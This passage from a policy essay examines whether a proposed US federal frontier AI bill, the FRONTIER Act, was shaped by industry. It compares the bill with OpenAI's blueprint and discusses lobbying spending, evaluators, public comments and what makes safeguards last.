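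An official could weaken the FRONTIER Act without any vote. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. But the bill sets no deadline for granting that first licence, so an Under Secretary could delay the requirement for years by processing applications slowly, while the preemption kept states from filling the gap.

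### What OpenAI asked for

On 2 June 2026, seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. It proposed that Congress adopt the main rules from California, New York and Illinois, then preempt state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The table compares the blueprint with the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

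| Feature | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "Severe" risks, including AI that speeds up its own development; no definition | Catastrophic risks, with numerical limits |
| Safety plans | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; official minimum requirements and an unredacted copy for the regulator |
| Government testing before release | Required for the most capable models | Not required |
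| Power to stop a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit, plus periodic assessments by certified organisations | Yearly audit, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers |
| Incident reports | Deployed models | All frontier models, within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection |
| Lawsuits | No blanket protection for developers | No new rule for developers; near-immunity for IVOs |
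| Federal purchasing | No untested frontier models | No rule |
| Cooperation between developers | Legal certainty for sharing safety information | No rule |
| State laws | Preempted for the same frontier risks | Preempted in three areas |
| Expiry date | None | None |

Under OpenAI's plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models and could recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. For example, if the center had the staff to test 12 models a year on time and developers submitted 20, eight could be released untested. So a company that wanted to avoid the test would only have to lobby to cut the center's budget. Khan suggests giving the center a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead.

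Khan worries most about who would define the measurements. OpenAI wanted the center to develop them with the companies, partly from data the companies supplied. Congress could then pass an even-handed law that still let developers influence which results counted as dangerous. In Khan's words, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan also asks why the government should not assess them itself, which might be quicker and would avoid evaluators who depend on developers' fees.

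OpenAI's principles also left room for less demanding laws. The blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, but two months earlier OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to limit when people could sue developers over disasters, such as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). The bill would have protected a developer only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Because of these conditions, the bill did not strictly contradict the blueprint.

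### Would a match prove capture?

The bill and the blueprint have a lot in common, but both draw on the same state laws. The timing also counts against the idea that the sponsors copied OpenAI. The U.S. House of Representatives draft that preceded the bill is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on 2 June, the day the blueprint came out. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call, described that draft as "long-expected". OpenAI could still have influenced the draft in private, or learned from the sponsors what to propose.

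The sponsors later narrowed the preemption and removed its three-year limit, which brought the bill closer to the blueprint, but consumer advocates had also wanted a narrower preemption. In other respects the bill requires less than OpenAI proposed. It doesn't require government testing before release or protect whistleblowers, although a company can safely endorse a strict rule that it expects Congress to drop.

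Some matches are stronger evidence of capture than others. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent suspicion that OpenAI captured the bill. A captured sponsor might include preemption 90 percent of the time and an independent one 60 percent, so finding it should raise the suspicion only to 27 percent. A clause relaxing antitrust law for AI developers would be stronger evidence. If captured sponsors would include one 30 percent of the time and independent sponsors 3 percent, finding it would raise the suspicion to 71 percent. Khan reads OpenAI's request for legal certainty about cooperation as a request for such a clause, but the bill does not contain one.

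Carpenter's test also requires proof that the industry moved the rule away from the public interest and meant to do so. Useful evidence would include successive drafts, a company's suggested wording, and a change that followed the company's request and the sponsors could not publicly justify. An independent estimate would have to show that the change left the public worse off. Little of this evidence is available. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on, but not which side it took, and members of Congress don't have to release their correspondence under freedom of information law. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, following a meeting with Senator Ted Cruz six days after the bill was introduced. The photograph is evidence of access, but not of what either man asked for or agreed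 to.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will gain

Buchanan answers the objection by arguing that people choose fair rules when they can't tell whom the rules will favour. His answer is weaker for AI rules, because AI developers can mostly tell whom those rules will favour.

A party that fears losing power has reason to protect its policies from the next administration. In 1946, Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act without recorded opposition. The act makes agencies publish draft rules and consider public comments. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast attribute its passage partly to the Democrats' fear of losing the presidency after holding it for 13 years. Tom Ginsburg made a similar argument about why new democracies create strong courts.

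AI in 2026 fits this account fairly well. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and neither party knows who will run the Commerce Department after the 2028 election. Both therefore have reason to limit how a Secretary could use the power to halt models, though President Trump would first have to accept a limit on his own administration. Uncertainty about elections gives the parties much less reason to restrain companies, because a party can keep taking developers' donations whether it wins or loses.

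### After a scare

A crisis can overcome the problem Olson described, because news coverage informs people who would never have looked up a bill. In 1962, Congress was weakening a drug bill until the thalidomide scandal reached American newspapers that summer, and it passed a stronger version within months. For this to work, the public has to understand what went wrong, and legislators need a suitable bill ready before the public loses interest.

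The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met the first condition. Representative Erin Houchin cited it when the sponsors introduced FRONTIER, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The same day, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on House legislation to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In August, senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge" (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

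In a second wave of alarm, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. So far these scares have produced many proposals and promises but no binding federal law, though a deadlier incident might change that.

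A crisis also helps anyone who already has a draft written. Khan warns that Congress may adopt a complete plan without much scrutiny if it arrives at an urgent moment, and that preemption and the structure of a new agency are the hardest parts to change later. A large developer can afford to keep such a plan ready. The FRONTIER Act was publicly criticized for at least seven weeks before it was introduced.

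### Lobbies on both sides

Organized groups may also check one another, if they want different things and have enough money to be heard. They disagreed about the June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes NetChoice, a technology industry group, objecting to an "aggressive auditing regime". The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, wanted the outside evaluators but thought states should keep leading on AI protections. The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the whole draft "a giveaway to the AI industry".

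The developers also disagree with one another. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar division over a Massachusetts proposal to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months.

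In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had written. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company known for promoting safety was now on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Rival lobbies worked here as the theory predicts, but only because the draft leaked. Otherwise, critics might have had nothing to object to until a legislator introduced the bill.

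The two sides' spending is less evenly matched. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February, *The New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

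Federal lobbying reports show another imbalance. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, although Meta's figure covers every subject it lobbies on. Anthropic also funds the Public First network, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helped found. This tie may not have changed his group's views, but legislators should not count the group and Anthropic as wholly separate voices.

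Competition between lobbies protects a safeguard only if at least one lobby is willing to fight for it. Future start-ups have no lobby, and ordinary users have a weak one. Randomly assigning evaluators would help both groups, but none of the main bills include it.

### Who gives regulators their evidence?

Much of FRONTIER's content would depend on rules the Under Secretary wrote after the law passed, including the conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators. The public could comment on drafts, but companies might dominate the process with technical material that officials could not check.

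Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses cited mostly websites, and cited 83 percent fewer research articles than websites.

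Many commenters cited their own organisation's work. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for about 55 percent of all such citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators with research through public comments. Companies may still have an information advantage, because a developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and those tests may be what an official most needs to know about. Tran and colleagues also excluded comments shorter than two pages and could not measure whether any source changed an official's mind. They mention a separate study of 854 federal rules,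 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a study of public comments doesn't capture.

### Rules that create their own defenders

A safeguard may survive if an organized group would lose something from its repeal. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with ones that did not. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but no strong group had a stake in keeping them out, and Congress soon added new ones. Airline deregulation lasted partly because airlines reorganized their businesses around it.

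Evaluators could play this part for AI audits. When the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan collected praise for FRONTIER, it quoted no AI developer, but it quoted Fathom, which promotes a market for independent verifiers, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. However, no IVO has a licence yet, so these supporters are hoping for a market they have not yet invested in. The 2002 accounting law is also a discouraging precedent, since audit firms earned fees from the new checks and Congress still granted the exemptions. Evaluators would also have more reason to defend the requirement to hire them than to keep the tests strict.

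State attorneys general might make better defenders. Most are elected and would have a public reason to resist losing their role in enforcing the federal duties. Unlike evaluators, they would not depend on developers for fees, though they might still want developers' campaign donations.
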